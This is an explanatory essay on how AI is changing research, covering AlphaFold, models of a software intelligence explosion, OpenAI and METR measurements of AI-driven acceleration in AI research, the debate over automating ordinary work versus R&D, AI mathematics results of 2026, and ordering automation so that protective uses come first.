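Finding a protein's three-dimensional structure used to take months or years of laboratory work. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released free predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins from its AI system AlphaFold2. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) summarises a study by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein of the research that followed. Only about 8% of the proteins they looked at had a known structure before the release. Excluding papers on structure itself, publications about the other proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to publications about that 8%, and by more than 35% by 2024.

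Early-stage drug experiments on the newly predicted proteins did not increase by a statistically significant amount, probably because companies want evidence that a protein matters in a disease before they look for a drug that acts on it, and collecting that evidence takes time. Researchers determined as many structures by experiment as before, although one might have expected this laboratory work to decline because of its exposure to AI. They often used AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point.

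Improving the same step can leave different bottlenecks in different fields. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) divides innovation into choosing a question, finding an idea, producing a design and testing it, and multiplies the four together, much as Gans and Goldfarb multiply the qualities of tasks. AI has been most useful for design. In drug discovery, this moved the bottleneck to clinical trials, which take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. In chip design, AI cut the time for laying out circuits from months to hours, but engineers still had to decide what to build, and to test the chips once they were manufactured.

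Software development has fewer physical steps, but it has bottlenecks too. A team in Google's Office of the CTO reports in a Google Cloud article that once AI agents sped up programming, code review and integration became the limit on releasing software. One set of changes was so large that no single reviewer could understand all of it.

Such limits are hard to see in advance because a task with spare capacity has no queue. Suppose a team can write eight changes a day and review ten. Nobody waits for a review, so the logs show no sign of a problem. If AI then writes a hundred changes a day, the team can release only ten, 25% more than before.

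A careful manager could have measured the reviewers' capacity beforehand and predicted that they would get through ten changes a day. But that figure applies to changes as long as the ones people write. If AI writes changes three times as long, the reviewers may get through only three or four a day, and a manager might learn this only by trying AI with one team and seeing where work piles up.

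## What happens if AI research is automated before other work?

AI companies employ people to design models, write training code, run experiments and interpret the results. If AI systems do part of this work, the companies can improve their models faster, and the improved models can then do more of the work or do it more cheaply. Automating the preparation of training data had a milder effect in the three-task example, because it made other work cheaper at a steady rate but did not speed up the automation of data preparation itself.

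AI research is also a likely candidate for early automation. Its tasks are done almost entirely on computers, and AI companies can try AI on their own work without persuading customers or waiting for robots. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that research will be the main way AI changes the economy, but many forecasts of very rapid change start from AI helping to build better AI.

A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI systems do the AI research, without added computing hardware or human staff. The definition holds hardware and staff fixed because a company that keeps buying chips and hiring researchers could progress faster for those reasons alone.

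### When the loop speeds up

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. If a new technique makes the AI twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. But ideas get harder to find. For example, AI companies have already removed duplicated text from their training data, and they can't gain from doing that again.

The outcome depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, twice as many researchers finish it in the same time, and progress stays steady. If it takes only 1.4 times as much, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If it takes four times as much, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress gradually slows.

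In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) use a number, r, to describe whether software progress would speed up once AI does the research. r is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research ever done doubles. Progress is steady if r is 1, accelerates if r is higher and dies out if r is lower. Eth and Davidson's estimates run from 1 to 4, and progress would accelerate at every value in that range except 1.

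They start from the point where AI does all AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks what happens while people still do some of it.

### Capability and efficiency

Many earlier models represent research as a single quantity, so enough bad researchers can replace any good one. Tadepalli objects that these models imply some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The objection also applies to replacing a good researcher with a million copies of a weak AI system.

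Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power, or compute. Efficiency multiplied by the amount of compute gives effective compute, X, measured in units of one human researcher's labour. If X is ten times L, the number of human researchers, AI supplies ten times as much labour as they do, but only on the tasks it can do.

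Tadepalli uses "efficiency" and "capability" more narrowly than usual. If a model that already writes code learns to write better code at the same cost, that counts as a gain in efficiency. Capability grows only when AI takes on a task it couldn't do before.

The model also includes only the compute that runs automated researchers and omits the chips that train new AI models or test ideas.

### How much a partly automated company could do

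Tadepalli combines research tasks in the way that Jones and Tonetti combine tasks in the economy, with σ at 0.61, a value from *GATE*. Suppose first that effective compute is unlimited. The staff leave every task that AI can do and concentrate on the rest, and the research they get done is

```
L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))
```

This is the earlier formula for free tasks whose workers move elsewhere, with α in place of the cost share. If AI can do half the tasks, the staff have twice as much time for each of the others, which doubles the amount of research. Unlimited output from the automated half raises it by a further factor of about 3, so research can reach at most about 5.9 times what the staff could do alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

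No company has unlimited compute. With a limited amount, the result is

```
R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))
```

as long as α is no more than X/(L + X). Above that point, AI can do so many tasks that its labour is spread thinly over them. Some of the staff then go back to tasks that AI can do, and research equals L + X, the total labour of people and machines.

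This table gives the amount of research as a multiple of what the staff could do alone:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective compute 10 times the staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 210 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 960 | 134,000 |

If a company's effective compute is equivalent to ten times its staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 90% increases research from 4.3 to 11 times the human-only level. Raising the share to 99% adds almost nothing more, because the company has run out of automated labour. When AI can do only half the tasks, the company is short of people instead, so a hundredfold increase in effective compute raises research from 4.3 to just 5.8 times the human-only level.

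Karnofsky's most troubling objection was that the last 1% of science could delay everything else. By these figures, a company whose AI could do 99% of research tasks would run short of compute long before it ran short of people. But the figures depend on σ. If σ were zero, so that nothing could make up for missing human work, the ceilings in the last column would be 2, 10 and 100.

### Two conditions for an explosion

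To turn this into a loop, Tadepalli makes capability and efficiency depend on the level of AI technology, A, which research raises:

```
growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)
1 − α = A^(−μ)
efficiency = c × A^η
```

β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is one half, quadrupling research only doubles the rate of progress. μ (mu) measures how strongly better technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, and η (eta) measures how strongly it raises efficiency. δ and c are constants.

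When compute is the limit, research grows in line with efficiency, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λη − β). It rises as AI improves only if λη is greater than β. When people are the limit, research follows the ceiling, which is proportional to A^(μ/(1 − σ)). The growth rate then rises only if λμ/(1 − σ) is greater than β. In the long run the tighter limit sets the pace, so an explosion requires both:

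```
efficiency returns = λη/β > 1
capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1
```

Efficiency returns are Eth and Davidson's r, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles when total research doubles.

A company can't make up for failing one condition by doing better on the other. If only efficiency improves, the company gets ever cheaper labour for the same tasks, while its staff fall behind on the rest. If capability improves without efficiency, a fixed workforce of automated researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

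In the model, AI never does all of the research, because α approaches 1 without reaching it, yet progress can still accelerate without limit if the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, by contrast, people kept the same 3% of tasks forever, and growth eventually fell to about 0.5% a year. If machines could never do a fixed 10% of AI research, research could never exceed about 370 times the human-only level, and progress would eventually slow as ideas got harder to find. So the fact that people still do some tasks in a laboratory is weak evidence that progress won't accelerate without limit. Checking whether they still do the same tasks a year later would be more informative.

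### Estimates from recent progress

There is no public record of what share of AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli uses time horizons to estimate how fast capability is growing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's tests of software and research tasks, the best models' horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

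Tadepalli then uses the human completion times of 96 METR tasks to estimate how much work lies beyond a given horizon. By his estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more compute, which an explosion can't rely on. He measures the growth of research input by the number of staff at AI companies, which has risen by a factor of about 2.36 a year.

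With these inputs, capability returns are 3.45, well above the required 1. Each doubling of total research cuts the human-only share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

Efficiency returns are much closer to the minimum for the loop to keep up its pace, which is that AI becomes at least twice as efficient each time total research doubles. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.51 times as efficient each year, only slightly faster than staff grows. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, so a doubling of total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

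All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of them at random from the range of published estimates:

| Result | Share of simulated cases |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and come from past AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it had the lower returns in 80% of cases. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

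Researchers disagree about efficiency more than anything else in the model. Tadepalli's preferred source estimates that openly available models need 3.2 times less compute each year to reach a fixed score on a test of science questions, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Another source, which counts only improvements that help models of every size equally, finds a total gain of about 2.6 times from 2012 to 2023. Other studies of returns to software research, in fields such as computer vision and chess, have central estimates both above and below 1.

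Full automation would not change these results much. If AI did every task, the staff could not slow anything down, and only the efficiency condition would remain. That condition holds in 56% of Tadepalli's cases, compared with 49% for both conditions together. He says studying full automation properly would require a different model, but his results suggest that going from automating nearly all research to automating all of it matters less than it does in models with a fixed set of human tasks.

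An explosion in this mathematical sense may also be slow. Suppose compute is the limit, nobody duplicates anyone's work, and efficiency returns are 1.07. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 4% less time than the last. If the first took a year, it would be about eleven years before a doubling took six months, and the equations would reach infinity only after about 23 years. With returns of 2, they would get there in about three and a half years. A government that wanted warning of an explosion would therefore need to know how far above 1 the returns are, as well as which side they are on. (Tadepalli himself suggests that regulators who want to slow the loop should aim at efficiency first.)

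### Compute for experiments

The model's most serious omission is compute for experiments. An automated researcher can propose a new way to train a model in minutes, but testing it may require thousands of chips for weeks. Those chips can't run more automated researchers at the same time. Tadepalli calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and describes his model as a theory of what AI labour can contribute, leaving the rest for later work.

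In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimate how easily research labour can substitute for research compute. Tadepalli reports that their estimates range from perfect complements, where more researchers are useless without more chips, to substitutes, where researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The explosion could fail if labour and compute are perfect complements and go ahead if they are substitutes.

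How much automation speeds up AI research depends largely on how large an experiment must be to be informative. If researchers can test an idea on a small model and trust the result for a large one, a bigger and cleverer staff can learn more from the same chips by choosing better tests. But if an idea has to work on a model nearly as large as the latest ones, the supply of chips limits the number of tests, and extra researchers mostly wait. More efficient software would reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given quality, but this would help less if companies keep making their best models larger.

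An episode at OpenAI gives some idea of how much researchers want compute. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted where staff could run its Astra model after seeing early signs that it had dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, compute for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (2026). But compute for the same kind of training on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. Researchers had other uses ready for almost all of the chips, as we would expect if a shortage of compute were already holding back experiments, though this doesn't show how valuable the extra experiments were.

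Tadepalli's model also leaves out AI that is better than any person at choosing what to study. An AI with good enough judgement to learn as much from one experiment as a human learns from ten would need far fewer chips. The model treats this as an efficiency gain on a single task, while some other forecasts treat it as a main cause of an explosion.

### A list of AI research tasks

Measuring how much AI can do of AI research requires a list of researchers' tasks. O*NET has an entry for computer and information research scientists, but its tasks are very broad. One is to analyse problems and develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

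Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running models and hardware, analysing results, and communicating. The "run" category, for instance, includes watching a training run for problems and getting it back on track. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times.

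Epoch AI's staff also rated each task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the work and reviews everything. At 4, it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI admits that the ratings are quite subjective.

The average of these ratings would be a poor measure of how close the loop is to running without people, because a laboratory that scored 4 on every task would still need people for all of them, like the accountant's firm whose software did 90% of every task. The list also describes how people do research now. AI systems may not need to write each other memos, and they may find ways of improving AI that don't resemble human research.

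Anthropic has a longer list, with 378 categories weighted by the time its staff spend on each. It has published only the totals, so Tadepalli had to rely on time horizons.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort the text and code that its AI agents produced for researchers. Between January and August 2026, the amount grew in every category. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs grew notably afterwards. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

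That measure counts tokens, and a planning decision such as "stop this project" takes far fewer tokens than code, so planning would have a small share even if agents did much of it. OpenAI's description of how its staff work is better evidence. People still choose the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge from records of the agents' work whether each task had succeeded, and to estimate how long a person would have taken. Estimated success rates generally rose from January to July, but over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

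In November OpenAI published new figures with an updated method, this time for tasks that agents completed without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises them:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and OpenAI cautions that researchers' choices may have changed. The rise overstates the agents' improvement if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well, and understates it if they now assign more ambitious tasks. In its September analysis, OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably harder to check and may be the ones where agents most need supervision.

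Success also depended on the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. This is a problem for Tadepalli's assumption that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. People may keep doing some short tasks for years, such as deciding which of two promising results to trust. If so, the human share of research is shrinking more slowly than time horizons suggest. But only a large error would affect his conclusion, because capability returns could fall by about two thirds before they became the tighter limit.

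### Why more activity is not equally faster progress

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, including time spent on failed attempts, and is not defined as equivalent to a day of a researcher's work. The figure therefore measures effort rather than output, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, described it as three days of research output for each human day.

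If an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, and AI could do half of all research tasks, Tadepalli's formula would put research at 3.2 times the human-only level. OpenAI's researchers seem to value agents less than that. In a survey described by EconoTimes, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. If so, 60 people with agents would do as much as 100 without them, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

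The same researchers would have given up only 30% of their compute. They apparently find compute harder to give up than colleagues, which fits the view that experiments are a bottleneck.

Spending has risen much faster than any estimate of productivity. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Emberson reports this growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But some of the increase may come from switching to more expensive models, and people usually start with the most valuable uses of a tool and add less valuable ones later.

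OpenAI's researchers are also writing code faster, and in August they ran more experiments per person than at any time since records began in January 2025. It is hard to infer the speed of progress from this, because the company had much more compute than in 2025 and could have run more experiments even without agents. An improvement also reaches a finished model only if someone thinks of it, builds the means to test it, chooses a good measure of success, notices any bugs and combines it with other changes in a large training run.

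Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project takes ten weeks: four to write code, two to wait for experiments, and four to choose the question and interpret the results. If agents make coding ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 weeks, and research moves about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take six weeks.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies this reasoning to the amount of code itself. If other work is a strict bottleneck, a team that spent half its time on coding can usefully write at most twice as much code, because everyone would then spend the whole week on the other work. If the amount of code has risen far more than that, either coding has replaced some of the other work or much of the new code is worth less than the old. For example, a researcher might run twenty variations of an experiment to avoid thinking hard about which three to run.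 This could be sensible when code is quick to write, but it wouldn't bring almost seven times as much progress as running the three.

### A direct estimate of the speed-up

Another measure is how fast the models themselves improve. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

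A twofold speed-up is close to what OpenAI's survey implies and well below the growth in agent use. But the figure is rough, since other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. The benchmarks also mostly contain tasks with clear answers, on which AI may be improving faster than on other tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

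Even a precise estimate of 2 would not show whether an explosion is under way, because agents that made researchers twice as productive and then stopped improving research would also double the pace once. In an explosion, the pace would keep rising without new chips or staff. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But while AI companies keep adding chips, it will be hard to tell how much of any further acceleration the loop could have produced by itself.

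## Would automating ordinary work matter more than automating research?

The United States spends about twenty times as much on labour overall as on labour for research and development (R&D). This ratio is central to Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's argument in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which Epoch AI published in April 2025. They were responding to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all described faster science as one of AI's main benefits.

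### The case for ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that automated all R&D and nothing else would be very valuable, probably adding at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they think the same technology would be worth more in other jobs.

Erdil and Barnett start with US labour productivity, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Around half of that growth came from giving workers more and better equipment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 percentage points to privately funded R&D, and Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public R&D, based on a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens. R&D therefore explains about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly 20%. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

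Erdil and Barnett also compare how much labour and R&D each affect output. A 1% increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6%, and they think a 1% increase in R&D raises it by about a fifth as much, or 0.12%. The R&D figure would still be only about 0.3% if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, which some economists assume but Erdil and Barnett consider unsupported. If AI automated labour broadly, the much larger economy could invest its extra output in more equipment and learn from producing more. They think growth could then reach ten times today's rate or higher.

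Their last premise is about ability. Research looks like the kind of reasoning that AI does well, but most research jobs also require other skills. They took the tasks of medical scientists from O*NET and judged whether an AI could do each one by reasoning alone, which for them includes writing, coding and mathematics:

| Task (shortened) | Importance score | Reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow safety procedures for toxic materials | 92 | No |
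| Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases and parasites | 91 | No |
| Plan and direct studies of disease | 87 | No |
| Prepare and analyse tissue and cell samples | 87 | No |
| Standardise drug doses and manufacturing procedures | 82 | Yes |
| Develop medical methods and instruments | 78 | No |
| Teach medical and laboratory procedures | 78 | Yes |
| Study human and animal health | 77 | No |
| Write journal articles | 75 | Yes |
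| Apply for grants | 75 | Yes |
| Investigate how diseases start and spread | 73 | No |
| Use equipment such as electron microscopes | 70 | No |
| Confer with health departments on safety standards | 67 | Yes |
| Advise doctors and other researchers | 60 | Yes |

Only six of the fourteen tasks passed, and only one of the top five did. Erdil and Barnett found a similar pattern when they had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of twelve research occupations. To do everything on the list, an AI would have to run long projects, work with colleagues, operate unfamiliar software and handle physical objects. With those abilities it could also do most other jobs, many of which demand less. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary work before it can fully take over research.

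### What past growth can and can't predict

The growth figures describe the average return to the R&D that people have done. AI might increase research by a far larger percentage than other work, because there is so much less research. Comparing a 1% increase in each hides this, since 1% more ordinary labour takes about twenty times as many workers as 1% more research labour.

Suppose AI supplies x times as much labour as today's researchers do. Erdil and Barnett's numbers imply that if all of this labour goes into ordinary work, output rises by a factor of (1 + x/20)^0.6. If it all goes into research, output eventually rises by a factor of (1 + x)^0.12, or (1 + x)^0.3 with the higher estimate.

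| Extra AI labour, relative to today's researchers | All in ordinary work | All in research, at 0.12 | All in research, at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 20 times | 52% | 44% | 149% |
| 100 times | 193% | 74% | 299% |

The first AI workers would therefore add more to growth by doing research than by doing ordinary work. With Erdil and Barnett's preferred figure, ordinary work becomes the better use once AI supplies about fifteen times as much labour as today's researchers. With the higher figure, that happens only once AI supplies about 360 times as much. The calculation favours research in one respect by assuming that laboratories and equipment grow along with the number of researchers. It also assumes that returns follow the same curve through a hundredfold increase, which nobody has observed.

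Past returns also come from human researchers, who take decades to train and can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day. AI researchers could work faster, and companies could copy the best ones. But Erdil and Barnett argue, as Benjamin Jones did about arithmetic, that code libraries and laboratory equipment have already automated much of research, yet progress sped up only slightly. That evidence was stronger in 2025, before coding agents became good. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, which suggests that partial automation can noticeably speed up at least one field.

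Another objection is that GDP misses much of what research is for. If a cheap pill replaced years of expensive treatment for a disease, spending on health care might fall while people lived longer. In Benjamin Jones's model of AI in research, the outcome can be longevity or national security as well as productivity, so a cure would count even if it added nothing to GDP. Even the economic benefits go mostly to people other than the firm that paid for the research. Open Philanthropy estimated, in a highly simplified calculation, that a dollar spent on R&D does about 45 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

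Barnett replied to critics that he and Erdil were not ranking technological progress below other goods. New technology also depends on people who build infrastructure, make tools and put inventions into use, and most of them are not researchers. A vaccine, for example, needs factories and nurses as well as a discovery, which answers the objection that the article dismissed cures. Barnett and Erdil claim that automating R&D alone would raise economic output by much less than automating other labour. But this comparison is only about economic output, so it doesn't show that automating ordinary work would matter more to someone whose main concern is curing disease.

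### Research without a laboratory

Medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research, which doesn't require tissue samples. Several of the tasks that failed the reasoning test, such as planning and directing studies, may not require physical work either. They require an AI that can manage a long project, an ability AI companies have worked hard on since 2025.

AI research has other features that favour early automation. Researchers' salaries are very high, so even an expensive AI system could be worth using. Few rules require a human to do the work. AI companies understand the job and have years of their own code and records to train on. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many failures, although each failed experiment still uses compute.

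AI might therefore learn to do AI research well before it can do research in general. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts this order. It argues that AI companies will put their best people on skills that speed up their own research, and that for a year or two publicly available models will be much worse at other tasks than they could be if companies gave those tasks more attention. Teachers and novelists would then experience automation later than AI researchers, but more abruptly.

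Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, agrees about what the companies are concentrating on, but doubts that the other abilities will follow quickly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programmers produce text, and the internet is full of their work. For most other jobs, there is plenty of writing about the work but hardly any record of someone doing it. For example, learning to predict every word of a politician's biography would not teach a model how to win an election.

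Automated researchers in a data centre could write practice exercises for other jobs, but they would have trouble telling whether better scores on those exercises meant better work. Reed concludes that AI companies will have to put their systems into many real businesses to get the data. If so, ordinary work matters as a source of training data as well as revenue.

One reply is that automated researchers might invent an AI that learns a new job from very little experience, as people do. Reed doubts that these researchers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test them on. Nobody has settled this, and Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess.

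Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the difference between "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, and "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI research to speed itself up, so research could accelerate while most businesses notice little. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than everything accelerating, though by their rough estimate the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They expect the fastest progress where answers are easy to check, and suggest that AI might solve old puzzles in mathematics while messier fields move slowly.

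### The mathematics results of 2026

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes six months of results by AI. In May, an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released hundreds of papers in October. AI also solved long-standing problems in theoretical computer science.

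On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several independent checkers accepted it and two tools confirmed that it proved the right statement. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

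Ordinary work changed much less, and most executives surveyed in 2026 had seen no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firms.

This weakens Erdil and Barnett's forecast that waves of highly disruptive automation would spread across the economy before AI brought explosive economic, medical or other technological progress. Mathematics changed dramatically without such waves. A supporter could fairly answer that proving theorems is not technological progress in their sense, and that they had listed it among the tasks AI could do by reasoning alone. But the results show that AI can transform a research field while most jobs remain much as they were, and the article gave little reason to expect that.

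The claim about full automation still holds, because solving problems is only part of research, even in mathematics. Someone also has to decide which questions are worth asking and explain the answers so that others can build on them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes an attempt to write a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide's second draft was 265 pages long and still assumed thirteen steps of the argument.

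Mathematics is also unusually easy to automate, because it needs no equipment and Lean can check any proof written in its language. Medical research has neither advantage. AI research is in between, since its experiments run on computers and produce scores, but large experiments are expensive and a good score can mislead. Williams notes that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles some of the mathematical work involved in improving AI models, so the same skill might speed up AI research. But the skill might also be of little use outside mathematics and coding, in which case AI could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle with ordinary tasks such as planning a wedding.

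### Revenue, growth and what happens next

Much of the disagreement comes from using "matters most" in different senses. If it means earning the most revenue, Erdil and Barnett are probably right that automating ordinary work matters more, because far more wages go to ordinary work and a company that pays for research keeps only part of the benefit. Erdil and Barnett advise AI companies to build agents that can browse the web and operate office software before models that reason like Nobel laureates. A company might still automate its own research first, because a better model is worth more to every customer.

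For economic growth, the answer depends on how much AI labour there is and how long one waits. The first AI researchers could add more to output than the same number of AI office workers, though the gains would take years. Once AI labour is plentiful, broad automation would add more to output than automating research, unless returns to research are well above Erdil and Barnett's estimate.

The case for research is strongest if "matters most" means having the greatest effect on what happens next. AI research employs few people, but better AI changes how soon machines can do every other job. A government that automated research on chips, weapons and hacking could also gain a large military advantage while its GDP barely changed.

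Even so, research can't get far ahead of the rest of the economy if it needs ever more chips. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. They write that if labour and experiments were as hard to substitute for each other in AI research, a software-only acceleration would stop before AI became ten times as efficient. Further acceleration would require more output from chip factories, power stations and their suppliers, which employ people in ordinary jobs. Estimates of σ for AI research vary widely, so the loop might run much further than that or stop sooner.

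The order of automation also affects how much warning the public gets. Erdil and Barnett expect public opinion to shift profoundly before AI transforms the economy, because millions of people will already have seen it take over jobs. If AI companies automate their own research first, few people outside those companies will lose work at that stage, and voters may have much less reason to pay attention.

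## Which tasks would make later automation safer if they were automated first?

The order in which tasks are automated can also determine how dangerous automation is. If AI takes over the design of new AI systems while people still test each system by hand, the same few testers will face a growing number of systems and understand each new one less well. Automating the testing first would give them help before the number of systems starts to grow.

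### Defence before offence

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfectly enforced ban is good enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal for others, such as tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere. People can still influence how fast each technology arrives, and sometimes which arrives first. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons.

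To use this idea, you have to know which technologies protect against which others. Bostrom wanted superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to come before self-replicating machines. He reasoned that it could help defend against those machines, while they would do little to make superintelligence safer. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the greater danger could accept his principle but reverse his order. Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) say in *Risk-sensitive innovation* that people must also be able to foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. They conclude that both are sometimes possible, and cite low-emission technologies as a case where managing the timing has reduced harm.

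Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies this idea to uses of AI, and recommends speeding up tools that help people anticipate what is coming, reach agreements, and counter particular dangers, such as automated safety research or screening for pandemic viruses. Even a small speed-up could matter if it means a protection is ready before the danger arrives. Suppose that 24 months from now AI will let amateurs design a dangerous virus, and that a system to screen DNA orders will be ready in 26 months. Finishing the system three months sooner would close the gap. If the system were 40 months away, the same speed-up would still leave 13 months of danger.

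Forethought suggests collecting examples of good work for AI to learn from, building tests that score the work, and persuading whoever controls computing power to devote some of it to protective uses. It prefers this to slowing down dangerous uses because one group can speed up protective uses alone, whereas a delay fails if anyone else goes ahead.

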